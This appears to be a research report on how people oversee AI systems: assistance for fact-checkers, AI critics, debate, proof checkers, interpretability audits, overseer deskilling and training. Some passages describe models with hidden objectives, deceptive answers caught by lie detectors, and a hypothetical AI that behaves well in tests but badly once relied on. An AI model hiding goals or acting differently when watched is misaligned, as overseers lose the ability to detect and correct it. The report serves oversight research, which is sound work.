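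The 45% is calculated from the other figures in its row. People who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did much better when the AI was right and much worse when it was wrong, despite several on-screen warnings that the information could mislead them. Adding the AI's confidence made little difference. Seeing the verdict and confidence score without the reasoning also made people significantly less accurate when the AI was wrong. The verdict alone did not, but this is weak evidence that it is harmless, because some of the comparisons that Jain and colleagues count as showing no harm came close to significance.

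Of the nine kinds of help Jain and colleagues tested, only the selected quotations significantly improved overall accuracy. The AI searched for the quotations and left the person to draw the conclusion. With nine kinds tested, the result could still be partly luck. If none of them worked and the tests were independent, there would be about a 19% chance that at least one would have a p-value as low as the quotations did (0.023).

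The best kind of help also depends on how often the AI is right. If assistance raises a person's accuracy by g when the AI is right and lowers it by l when the AI is wrong, it helps overall only if

pg > (1 − p)l

where p is the AI's accuracy. Reasoning and a verdict might therefore be the best help on sentences where the AI is nearly always right. But on those sentences the organisation could use the AI's verdict and save the cost of a person.

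### Practice did as well as the best assistant

In a later round of the study, people from the same pool had become more practised at checking facts. Without help, they scored 74.1% on the difficult sentences, compared with 67.3% for the earlier unassisted group and 73.3% for the earlier group that saw quotations. Practice therefore seems to have helped about as much as the best assistance. Quotations did not significantly help the practised workers, and those who saw the AI's full output with its confidence did worse, at 70.0%.

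This wasn't a randomised comparison of practice and assistance. Weaker workers may have dropped out between rounds, and some people may have seen the same sentences before. But the result fits the evidence that practice on the task itself works, and it suggests that an assistant designed for beginners can hinder people who have learned the job. A bonus for accuracy made less difference than practice or assistance. It raised the unassisted score only from 67.3% to 68.9%, a difference that could easily be chance.

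Taking a majority vote, which requires no AI, brought a larger gain. In a follow-up, 264 people checked sentences with the help of quotations. On the difficult sentences, individuals scored 75.1% and their majority vote scored 84.5%. When Jain and colleagues used these votes for the difficult sentences and the AI's verdict for the rest, overall accuracy reached 91.3%. Some of these people had taken part before, so practice may partly explain these results.

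### What usually happens when people work with AI

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. People with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The combination beat both by 0.46 when the human was stronger, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was stronger. Recchia and colleagues note that the studies from 2022 and 2023 alone showed no overall effect.

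Vaccaro and colleagues cite a team that used the same set-up for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with the AI 69%. In identifying birds, the AI was also right 73% of the time, but people alone scored 81% and people with the AI 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If so, AI assistance can't fully replace skill, because people need some skill to use the assistance well.

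In *AutoAnalysis*, published in October, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) updated their work to cover newer systems. They used AI agents to find and read the studies and to extract 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, and again did worse than the better of people alone or AI alone, by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 results, because few studies had tested the AI by itself.

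In the update, when the human was better than the AI, the combination did not beat the human alone by a wide margin. Combinations did better, though, when people and AI handled different parts of a task, similar to how DeepMind's rule divided up the sentences. These patterns are only correlations, and the researchers checked just 30 papers at each stage of the agents' work.

### Critiques

An AI critic looks for faults in another AI's work and describes them to the overseer. If a critique points to a failure on line 40 of a program when a list is empty, the reviewer can check for that fault instead of deciding whether the whole program is correct. OpenAI first tried this with summaries of stories and articles, and in 2022 people who saw the critiques found about 50% more flaws than people who didn't.

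By 2024 the company had also built a critic for code, CriticGPT. Leike (2024), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes how researchers trained it:

1. A person takes code written by ChatGPT and inserts a bug.
2. The person records what the bug is.
3. The critic reads the altered code and writes a critique.
4. Training rewards critiques that are helpful and point out flaws.

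The critic got better at finding inserted bugs, but Leike called the verdict on whether it helped people "a resounding 'maybe'." In one test, people had to tell working code from faulty code without running it. Those with the critic did slightly better on average, but the difference could have been due to chance.

*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) reports that the 2024 critics also sometimes described bugs that weren't there, and that a person working with a critic did so less often than the critic alone. Suppose an AI writes 1,000 code changes, of which 950 are correct, and a critic flags 40 of the 50 faulty ones and 95 of the correct ones. A reviewer who rejects every flagged change and approves the rest makes the right decision on 895, fewer than the 950 from approving everything. A reviewer who instead checks each flag and judges nine in ten correctly makes the right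 decision on about 976. The critic helps only the second reviewer, who has to know enough about software to check the flags.

AI reviewers have improved a great deal since then. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) tested them on bugs that people had found and fixed in real projects. The best reviewer used Claude Opus 5 and could make up to five comments on each change. It identified 79.6% of the bugs that people had caught before the code was merged into the main program, and 64.2% of those that people had caught only afterwards. The reviewers did much worse on private company code than on public code, and had more trouble with bugs that involved several parts of a program.

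If a critique is also too hard to judge, another critic could criticise it. Wen, Lou and colleagues tested this idea with 32 graduates in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025). On school mathematics questions, people who answered directly were right 66% of the time. People who compared two of those answers scored 83%, and people who compared two critiques of the answers scored 91%. Some of the gain comes from using more people's work, since a vote among five direct answers scored 82%. But the people who compared critiques scored nine points higher than that vote, which suggests that the critiques also helped.

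The gains were smaller when an AI wrote the answers and critiques. On harder mathematics questions, one model scored 63% and people alone scored 44%. People scored higher than the model when they judged its answers (69%), its critiques (70%) or its critiques of critiques (66%), but each set of human tests was small. If each set had 64 questions, as the earlier tests did, a lead of five or six points amounts to three or four questions. Judging critiques of critiques brought no further improvement.

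### Debate

In a debate, two AI systems, often copies of the same model, defend opposite answers, and a human overseer, called the judge, reads the exchange and chooses between them. Proponents hope that a false answer is harder to defend than to attack, so the honest side can point out a flaw the judge would have missed.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarises the mixed results of earlier experiments. In 2022, short debates did not help people answer hard reading questions. In 2023, debate did better than a single adviser when the debaters could see a text hidden from the judge. When researchers later removed that advantage, AI judges who read a debate did not consistently beat AI judges who answered directly.

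Carro and colleagues' own experiments, from October 2026, are the most recent with human judges and involved 507 people. Each question was about a little-known development in science or technology, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules), and had one true and one false answer. Judges chose an answer, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and then chose again. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words.

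Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. With a single AI adviser, who argued for an assigned answer that might be true or false, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The debate gain was statistically significant, but the judges had started below the 50% expected from guessing because the researchers had deliberately included many people with false beliefs about the topic. If the debate had only confused them into guessing, their accuracy would still have risen to about 50%. The 57.6% corresponds to 53 of 92 judges, which is not clearly better than guessing. Better evidence comes from also counting the people who read debates before taking part in group discussions. About 61% of this larger group were right after reading a debate.

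The judges would have done much better by asking an AI for the answer. Several weaker models, such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, got between 85% and 93% of these questions right without reading any debate. Debate is meant for questions where nobody can trust the AI's direct answer, so this comparison doesn't show that debate is useless. But an overseer who scores 58% after reading a debate hasn't shown that they can supervise a model better than by simply accepting its answers.

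When Carro and colleagues combined the votes of small groups of judges and gave more weight to confident judges, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussion after the debate did not improve accuracy further. Results for AI judges were mixed. GPT-5.2 rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance.

DeepMind's workers gained nothing from debate either, but that was a weak test because the AI had not been trained to argue for both sides, and people had to read twice as much text as with any other kind of help. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which debate did best among four oversight games, although every method worked less well as the supervised system became stronger. AI companies don't seem to depend on such methods yet. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated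 AI Research* (2026) finds no documented case of a leading lab using scalable oversight protocols in production.

### Proof checkers

In mathematics, a tool can do nearly all the checking. People or AI systems can write theorems and proofs in a programming language called Lean, and a small program inside it, called the kernel, checks that every step follows from the rules. If any step fails, the kernel rejects the proof, no matter who wrote it or how convincing it sounds.

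The computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Anthropic published in 2026 shows how much work this can save. A person who wants to rely on such a proof doesn't need to read it. They have to check that it introduces no extra assumptions and that the formal statement means what Fermat meant: for positive whole numbers a, b and c, and any whole number n greater than 2,

aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

The statement is short enough for someone who knows some mathematics to check in minutes. But the kernel can't detect that a statement is too weak. If the statement covered only even values of n, the kernel would accept a proof of it, and a careless reader might think the whole theorem had been proved.

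This danger is greater for software. Suppose a company wants a program that sorts a list of customers by name, and asks an AI to prove that the program's output is always in alphabetical order. A program that deletes every customer meets that condition, because an empty list has no names out of order. The company also needs a proof that the output contains the same customers as the input. An overseer who knows why the company wants the list is more likely to notice the missing condition.

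Proof checkers therefore change which skills an overseer needs. Reading a formal statement takes some logic, so a logic course could help more here than in ordinary code review. The overseer also has to know what the statement should say, which takes knowledge of the subject. The method covers only things that people can state exactly, so it can't check, for example, whether a grey patch on a scan is blood.

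Test suites are weaker than proofs, which can cover every possible input, but they are more widely useful. They run a program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the right answers. A passed test shows only that the program works on that input, so someone still has to choose tests that would expose the likely faults.

### Looking inside a model and reading its records

Some problems don't show up in any single output. In 2025 Anthropic tested whether investigators could find such a problem, in an exercise it called an auditing game. It trained a language model with a hidden objective, which was to do whatever it had learned that reward models (AI systems that score answers during training) rate highly, even when this didn't serve the user. Four teams then looked for the problem without knowing what it was. The three teams with access to the model's internal parameters and training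 data found the objective, while the fourth, which could only send the model messages, did not.

The successful teams searched the training data, questioned the model, and used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into parts that people can try to interpret. The result suggests that even skilled investigators may fail without the right access. But there were only four teams, which may have differed in skill, and the three successful ones had several advantages at once. The game can't show which advantage mattered most, or how well less expert people would have done with the same access.

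Overseers can read transcripts of what AI agents did as they carried out tasks in many steps. But one collection of transcripts can contain 400 million tokens, or pieces of words, which would take one person years to read. In *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, Schwettmann describes Docent, a tool from the research organisation Transluce that helps with this. The user describes a behaviour, such as flattery, in ordinary words, and Docent turns the description into detailed rules for deciding whether a transcript contains it. Experts can comment on the rules before anyone relies on them. Schwettmann gives no figures on whether people who use Docent find more problems.

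A tool can make transcripts easier to read without making people better at finding errors in them. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes three studies of 12 people each with a web-browsing agent. In one task, the agent had to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer, even with a person supervising.

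The researchers then designed a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. Studies this small can't rule out a useful gain in accuracy, but the extra confidence is a concern. People who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent had followed a reasonable process, and a clear summary can make a process look more reasonable than it was.

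### Can one AI check another?

The main objection to AI assistance is that it may be circular. If people can't trust one AI system, they may have no better reason to trust a second one that learned from similar data. Suppose a coding model and its critic each miss 20% of a certain kind of fault. If their misses are unrelated, both miss the same fault only 4% of the time. If they miss exactly the same faults, the critic adds nothing and the figure stays at 20%. In general, when each misses a share m, the share that both miss is

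m² + ρm(1 − m)

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. With m at 20% and a correlation of 0.5, both miss 12%, so the critic still removes some of the risk, but far less than a company would expect if it treated the two as independent.

One reply is to use a critic from another company, though the evidence for this is mixed. *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026) compared critics from the coding model's own provider with critics from a different one. It found no clear difference in one experiment and an advantage for the outside provider in another, but the systems also differed in other ways. Vaccaro and colleagues, who used a second company's model to check their own agents' work, warn that models from different families may still make similar errors.

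People and AI can also miss the same errors. The best AI code reviewer did worse on bugs that people had missed before merging than on those they had caught. Some bugs are probably harder for any reviewer. Still, the AI caught nearly two-thirds of the bugs that people had missed, so their mistakes overlapped only partly.

A second reply is that finding a fault can be much harder than checking that it exists. A critic may have to search thousands of lines of code to find a bug, but if it gives an input that makes the program crash, a reviewer can confirm the bug by running the program, without trusting the critic's judgment. But the argument works only for faults that the critic reports. If the critic reports no faults, the reviewer can't tell whether the code is sound or the critic has missed the same thing as the model that wrote it. Debate between two copies of a model has the same weakness,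 because neither copy can point out a fault that neither can detect.

A company can estimate how often this happens by planting faults and counting how many the critic misses. Leike recommends such tests but warns that it is hard to make planted faults resemble natural ones. A critic could catch every bug that a person thinks to insert and still miss the bugs that related models tend to write.

The safest kinds of help rely least on the AI's opinion. Lean's kernel checks a proof independently of the model that wrote it. In DeepMind's study, a simple program ensured that quotations came word for word from the search results, so the AI could not invent them, though it could still choose misleading ones.

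Another approach is to look for signs of deception in the supervised model's internal activity. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, trained a simple detector to do this. During the model's training, the detector sends suspicious answers to an expensive reviewer who is better at recognising the truth, and the rest to a cheaper one. With the detector at its most sensitive, the share of answers that were deceptive and escaped detection fell from 34% for the smallest model to 14% for the largest. But for one family of models, a detector trained on one kind of deception wrongly flagged between 43% and 67% of honest answers when used on another kind, compared with 1.9% when the training data matched the task. The study did not test whether the method helped human reviewers.

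### How the gains compare with training

The measured gains from AI assistance are larger than those from training, but they aren't directly comparable because they measure different things. People with generative AI outperformed people alone by about half a standard deviation, while lessons against bias reduced errors by about a quarter of one. However, a person with no skill could make a large gain by copying a good AI's answers, and this would add nothing to oversight. To compare assistance and training fairly, researchers would have to measure how far each raises accuracy above the deference baseline. Most studies of training couldn't measure this because they involved no AI.

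Nobody seems to have run a randomised trial that compares training with assistance for overseers of code, medical scans or AI agents. The DeepMind study comes closest. It found similar gains from practice and from quotations on the same sentences, but the comparison was not randomised. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that most controlled studies of oversight use artificial checking tasks, so even a good trial might not predict what happens at work.

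People may also need practice to benefit from assistance. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis. The typical study gave people one session of about 30 tasks, without practice or feedback on which answers were right. Only ten papers included such feedback. When people had AI explanations but no feedback, they and the AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.31 standard deviations. With both explanations and feedback, they did better by 0.30, although the interval for that estimate runs from −0.18 to 0.48.

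A plausible reason is that feedback teaches people which explanations to believe. But none of the studies varied feedback alone, so other differences between them could explain the result. An employer could test this by randomly giving some fact-checkers practice with feedback, some an assistant that finds quotations, some both and some neither, and measuring their accuracy on new sentences with the help they will have at work.

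## What happens to overseers' own skills when AI does the checking?

People seem to need practice and feedback to use AI assistance well, but assistance also takes away some of their practice. A radiologist whose tool has done most of the searching for five years may be worse at noticing the tool's mistakes, and one who trained with the tool from the start may never have learned to notice them.

AI could weaken overseers in three ways. Beginners may never learn to check work themselves, and experts may lose the skill through disuse. Experts may also keep the skill but stop using it, because checking a tool that is nearly always right feels like a waste of time. A fall in overseers' accuracy alone doesn't show which of these has happened, and each needs a different remedy.

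### Do experienced doctors get worse?

The best-known evidence on experts comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor moves a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools can mark suspicious spots on the video as the doctor works. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before the centres introduced such a tool and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 procedures after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

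The study compared two periods, so anything else that changed between them could explain the fall. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), points to workload. The total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, and busier doctors may have searched less carefully. The total also implies that doctors used AI in 734 of the later procedures. If they tended to use it for patients who were more likely to have adenomas, there would have been fewer to find in the remaining patients. The fall remained after statistical adjustment, but the adjustment could not account for differences the researchers hadn't measured.

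The researchers told The Hospitalist that detection rates fell more at centres where they had started higher, and took this as a sign that even highly skilled doctors are affected. Regression to the mean would produce the same pattern, because some of those centres probably had an unusually good three months before the tool arrived.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they had it, and after the researchers took it away. The table shows how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

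| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The tool helped the less experienced doctors while they had it, and neither group was significantly worse afterwards than at the start. This is only moderately reassuring. The experienced doctors got no measurable help from the tool, so they may never have relied on it. The confidence interval for their change is also consistent with a fall to about 23%. By the last phase, the less experienced doctors were on average 17 months further into the study, so ordinary learning could have hidden a loss of skill.

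Both studies could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when the researchers measured their unassisted work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may fade once the AI is gone. That would suggest that doctors lose a habit more than a skill, since a doctor who had forgotten what an adenoma looks like would have to relearn it. The Polish researchers also point to effort, writing in a passage quoted by Scientific American that continuous exposure to such tools can make clinicians "less motivated, less focused".

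### Learning with an assistant at hand

The evidence on beginners is better, because several researchers have assigned access to AI at random. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, studied nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school. In four 90-minute mathematics sessions, some pupils practised with an ordinary GPT-4 chat interface and others with a version designed to protect learning. Grades on the practice problems were 48% higher with the ordinary version than without AI, and 127% higher with the protective one. When the pupils then worked without AI, those who had used the ordinary version scored 17% lower than those who had never had access. The protective version largely prevented this harm.

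Knowledge at Wharton reports that pupils who used AI overestimated how much they had learned. Employers therefore can't rely on staff to notice when they aren't learning.

An experiment with programmers is closer to oversight. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python code library that none of them had used. Half could use an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI on the ideas behind the library, reading code, and finding errors in it. Anthropic, where Shen and Tamkin did the work, reports average scores of 50% for the AI group and 67% for the group without AI. (The paper also reports a gap of 4.15 points on a 27-point quiz, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17.) The AI group did not complete the tasks significantly faster.

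The gap between programmers with and without AI was largest on questions about finding faults, the skill a code reviewer needs most. Those without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them alone, and they probably learned from this, as we would expect from error management training.

Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of the AI group and sorted most of its members by how they had used the assistant.

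| How they used the AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Began with questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
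| Had it find and fix their errors repeatedly | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged about 69%, roughly the same as the programmers without AI, and the 12 in the last three averaged about 33%. These people chose their own way of working, and the ones who asked good questions may already have been better or more interested programmers, so the gap is not enough to conclude that staff should ask for explanations.

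Another experiment shows how misleading such comparisons can be. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026), people solved fraction problems with or without GPT-5, then did the last three without it. In the better controlled of the paper's two fraction experiments, people who had been given AI solved 71% of those last problems and the control group solved 77%. Within the AI group, people who said they had mostly asked for answers solved 65%, those who had asked for hints solved 76%, and those who said they hadn't used the AI at all solved 89%. The non-users had worked in much the same way as the control group, so their 12-point lead over it must mostly come from differences between the people themselves, even though the groups had done about equally well on a short test at the start.

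The protective tutor in Turkey is therefore better evidence that the type of help matters, because there the researchers decided who got which version.

A large university trial that attracted attention in October 2026 had a worse result. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues randomly chose which of 30 instructors would offer their students an AI tutor, in courses with 2,379 students. In comparisons between sections of the same course, final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower with the tutor, and participation in online course activities was 0.90 standard deviations lower. About 74% of the students' requests were for information, explanations or solutions, and fewer than 1% were for feedback on their own work.

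The trial is weak evidence about how AI affects skill, however, because few students used the tutor. Bartanen (2026) points out in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* that only about 15% of students with access ever opened it, and only two instructors ended the term with it set to guide students towards an answer instead of giving one. If the whole effect came from that 15%, their grades must have fallen by about 2.5 standard deviations on average, enough to take an average student almost to the bottom of the class. Chance differences between the 30 instructors are a more believable explanation, at least for part of the gap.

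AI can also improve what people can do without it. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports that students in classes with AI tools designed by their own instructors scored 0.32 standard deviations higher (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.59). Most of the tests were supervised paper exams, where students couldn't copy answers from a chatbot. *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 2025) also reports that an AI tutor improved learning in an experiment with 334 university students.

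These tools were meant to teach, but most overseers use tools meant for getting work done, like the assistant in the programming experiment. An employer who wants junior staff to learn from such tools will probably have to arrange it deliberately. The employer also has to test them without AI to see whether they have learned. *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning* (2026) describes a course on mathematical proofs in which students with early access to AI got higher homework marks than their classmates but did no better on an exam taken without AI.

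### Telling lost skill from lost habit

An employer could test overseers on cases without AI to see whether they still have the skill, and on cases with AI advice that is sometimes wrong to see whether they still use it. Suppose a radiologist finds 85% of bleeds when she works alone, but only 50% of equally difficult ones when she works with an AI tool and a tester has removed its marks from those bleeds. She still has the skill but has lost the habit of using it when the tool is on, so a refresher course in anatomy would be of little use to her.

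People can stop checking long before they forget how. Parasuraman and Manzey attribute complacency to other tasks competing for a person's attention, which requires no loss of knowledge. The fraction experiments suggest that people can also become less persistent. In the first experiment, people who had just lost access to their AI skipped 20% of the test problems, compared with 11% in the control group. In the second, the difference was smaller (10% against 7%) and could have been due to chance. Participants' pay didn't depend on their answers, so professionals may be less ready to give up.

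### Practice without the AI

Aviation has long dealt with this problem, because autopilots do most of the flying on a typical airline flight. US rules require airline pilots to have made at least three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days. In 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration, the US regulator, warned that errors in manual flying had increased. It encouraged airlines to have their pilots fly by hand more often when conditions were suitable, but left the amount of practice to the airlines.

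The type of practice matters too. In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues published a test of 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could mostly still control the aircraft and scan the instruments, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that automation usually did, such as tracking their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. The equivalent for a radiologist is deciding what a scan shows when AI hasn't marked it.

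Unassisted work alone may not be enough to maintain skills. The Polish doctors still did almost half of their procedures without AI, and if the fall in detection was real, that practice didn't prevent it. A doctor who misses an adenoma usually doesn't find out, at least not soon. Practice cases with known answers would show doctors what they missed.

People also have to actually practice without AI. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the programmers assigned to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did after stricter instructions. A hospital that schedules unassisted sessions should switch the tool off instead of asking people to ignore it.

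### Answering first

Overseers could also record their own answers before they see the AI's. A radiologist who reads 50 scans a day could do this for five of them and get more than 1,000 unassisted readings a year. Her patients would still benefit from the tool, because she would see its output before making a final decision. The hospital could also review her unassisted answers and notice if they got worse.

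We lack evidence that this preserves skill over months. The closest support comes from the emergency doctors who answered hard questions about head scans before reading the explanations, but they took the test right after the lesson. The radiologist may also learn the tool's mistakes when it wrongly contradicts her, so a second expert or a later scan should settle some of the disagreements.

### Planting errors

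Planting errors is a more direct way to maintain the habit of checking. Airport security software already adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags, then shows screeners whether they caught the fake weapons. Similarly, a hospital could occasionally hide one of the AI's correct marks on a scan or add a false one, then reveal the change before anyone acts on the scan.

The best reason to expect this to work is the spacecraft experiment by Bahner and colleagues, in which experiencing failures helped more than being warned about them. That benefit didn't extend to a new kind of failure, so the hospital should vary the errors.

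Planted errors can also show whether someone is getting worse, but slowly. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a fall in someone's catch rate from 80% to 70%, a hospital would need about 290 planted errors before the fall and 290 after. At one a day, each set would take more than a working year. Ten radiologists would together get through a set in about six weeks, so the hospital could detect a decline across the department much sooner than in any one person. It would also need correct cases, to check that people weren't just rejecting more of everything.

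### Asking people to explain

Some institutions have begun to test understanding directly. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, requires every paper submitted for its 2027 meeting to come with a video of an author explaining the work. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says that AI has made it much easier to produce papers on important open problems without understanding them. According to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, the video should last 20 to 30 minutes and show the author, who may use AI to prepare the slides but must give the talk personally. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk alone.

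Nobody yet knows how well this works. An author could rehearse an explanation that an AI wrote, and viewers of a video can't ask questions. Overseers have to find the flaw in a wrong proof, which is harder than explaining a correct one.

Live questions would be a harder test, and preparing for them may help people learn. *What's Old Is New* (2026) describes a probability course that graded some students on weekly small-group tutorials instead of written homework. Those students learned more than students in the ordinary version of the course. STOC expected 1,200 to 1,600 submissions and could hardly question every author, but a company with 40 code reviewers could ask each one once a month to explain why a change they had approved was safe.

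## Is general training still worth trying where no experts exist?

Asking reviewers to explain a code change works because somebody at the company already knows what makes a change safe. Practice cases and planted errors also need somebody who knows the right answers. But a more capable AI may fail in ways that nobody has studied. It might, for example, behave well in every test and badly once a company depends on it. Nobody has experience catching that kind of failure, so trainers have no experts to interview or past cases to use.

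The case for general training is strongest where no experts exist. If the failures are new, an organisation can't teach people to recognise them. It can only teach people how to approach unfamiliar problems, for example by noticing inconsistencies, thinking of several explanations, and looking for evidence that would distinguish between them. The poor record of far transfer also matters less here, because general training looks weak mainly in comparison with specific practice, which may not be available. Even a small chance of a modest gain could be worth a few weeks of someone's time.

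### Practising on problems that do have answers

Raymond Arnold, who works on the discussion forum LessWrong, has developed this idea most fully. He had in mind alignment researchers, who try to make advanced AI safe, more than people who check single outputs. The most respected alignment researchers disagree about which parts of the problem are hard and even about what counts as progress, so a newcomer can't simply copy the best researchers.

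In *Feedbackloop-first Rationality* (2023), Arnold argues that such problems are hard largely because people rarely find out whether they were right. He predicts that people can still get better at them by practising on difficult problems with clear answers, studying how they reached each answer, and looking for exercises that more closely resemble their real work. He began with *Thinking Physics*, a book of puzzles that need little maths. The learner works on a puzzle until they are 95% confident, checks the answer, and asks how they could have thought better. Learning something new about how to think matters more than being right. Over time, the learner also checks whether they are improving at the puzzles and at their job.

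Arnold sketched a test of whether the skill transfers. A large group would spend a few months on problems from several very different fields, in a random order for each person, while a control group would not do the programme. If general skill grows, people who get a particular problem late in the programme should do better on it than people who get it early. Comparing people on the same problem would keep differences in difficulty between problems from affecting the result. But late solvers might do better only because they had got used to this kind of exercise, or because the weakest people had left by then. Arnold expected the test to be expensive, and his follow-up reports from 2024 don't include it.

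*Rationality Research Report* (2024) describes smaller experiments, with exercises that include answering GPQA's specialist science questions, finding a bug in a small program without running it, and writing at least five plans for a real goal and estimating the value of each. Arnold needed about 40 hours over two weeks to get noticeably better at physics puzzles, and 30 to 50 hours to do so at a video game. Both gains were slow, and both were on the task being practised. Arnold found this kind of practice exhausting and turned to skills that people might learn in about a week, especially the habit of comparing a favourite plan with serious alternatives.

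In 2024, nine people came to a four-day workshop on these skills, and two dropped out. Arnold writes in *"Fractal Strategy" workshop report* that he thinks nobody made a major change to a long-term plan, and that it was too early to tell whether any new habits would last. On average, participants would have paid up to about $800. They rated the workshop 5.5 out of 7, where 4 meant about as worthwhile as whatever else they could have been doing. These figures don't measure whether anyone's judgment improved, and people can be wrong about whether training helped them. Nearly all the Australian agency staff believed their course in comparing faces had made them better at it, although it hadn't.

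### What critics said

Arnold's readers mostly accepted that skills carry over between related activities, as when someone with dance experience picks up a martial art quickly. They doubted that practice on puzzles would help in fields very unlike puzzles. Arnold replied that he doesn't need transfer that broad, because the fields he cares about are all technical and new. He compares his skills to arithmetic, which is useful wherever a problem requires it but doesn't make people better at everything. People still have to practise noticing when a problem requires a skill, which was also the hard part for the people who learned the law of large numbers.

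One reader asked why someone who wants to get good at a problem shouldn't just practise that problem, which is surely more efficient if the problem has clear answers. If it doesn't, the reader added, nobody can tell whether the general training helped. Arnold's proposed test wouldn't resolve this second difficulty, since all of its problems would have known answers. He wants other people to write test questions from fields he knows nothing about, so that he can't accidentally teach to the test. Improvement on those questions would be good evidence that the training transfers to new subjects, but not that it transfers to questions nobody can answer yet.

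A critic of the follow-up report doubted that there is much general skill to teach. Advice such as "break the skill into parts" leaves far too many options unless someone who knows the field rules most of them out. The critic guessed that about 95% of a useful method would be specific to the field. Research on doctors loosely supports this guess, since experienced doctors did better than students using much the same method.

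Quick feedback may even train the wrong skill. Another commenter argued that early science is mostly a search for the right question, whereas a physics puzzle supplies the question. Charles Darwin boarded the *Beagle* believing that species never change, and it is hard to see how feedback on his existing ideas would have suggested otherwise. Arnold answered that alignment researchers already drift towards questions with easy feedback, and that he wants to help them devise ways to get feedback on vaguer ones. Both sides argued from examples, and neither had evidence from a trial.

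### An earlier attempt

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a Californian non-profit, had already spent years on a similar project. It taught thinking skills in four-day workshops, and some of its staff hoped this would help people make progress on the risks of AI.

In *2015 Longitudinal Study*, CFAR's Dan Keys compared 135 participants' answers from shortly before a workshop and about a year after it. They had become happier (by 0.19 standard deviations), more conscientious (0.24) and more satisfied with their work (0.36). These people were motivated adults, unlike the students in most trials. But the study had no control group, and people may sign up for a workshop when life is going badly and then recover for other reasons.

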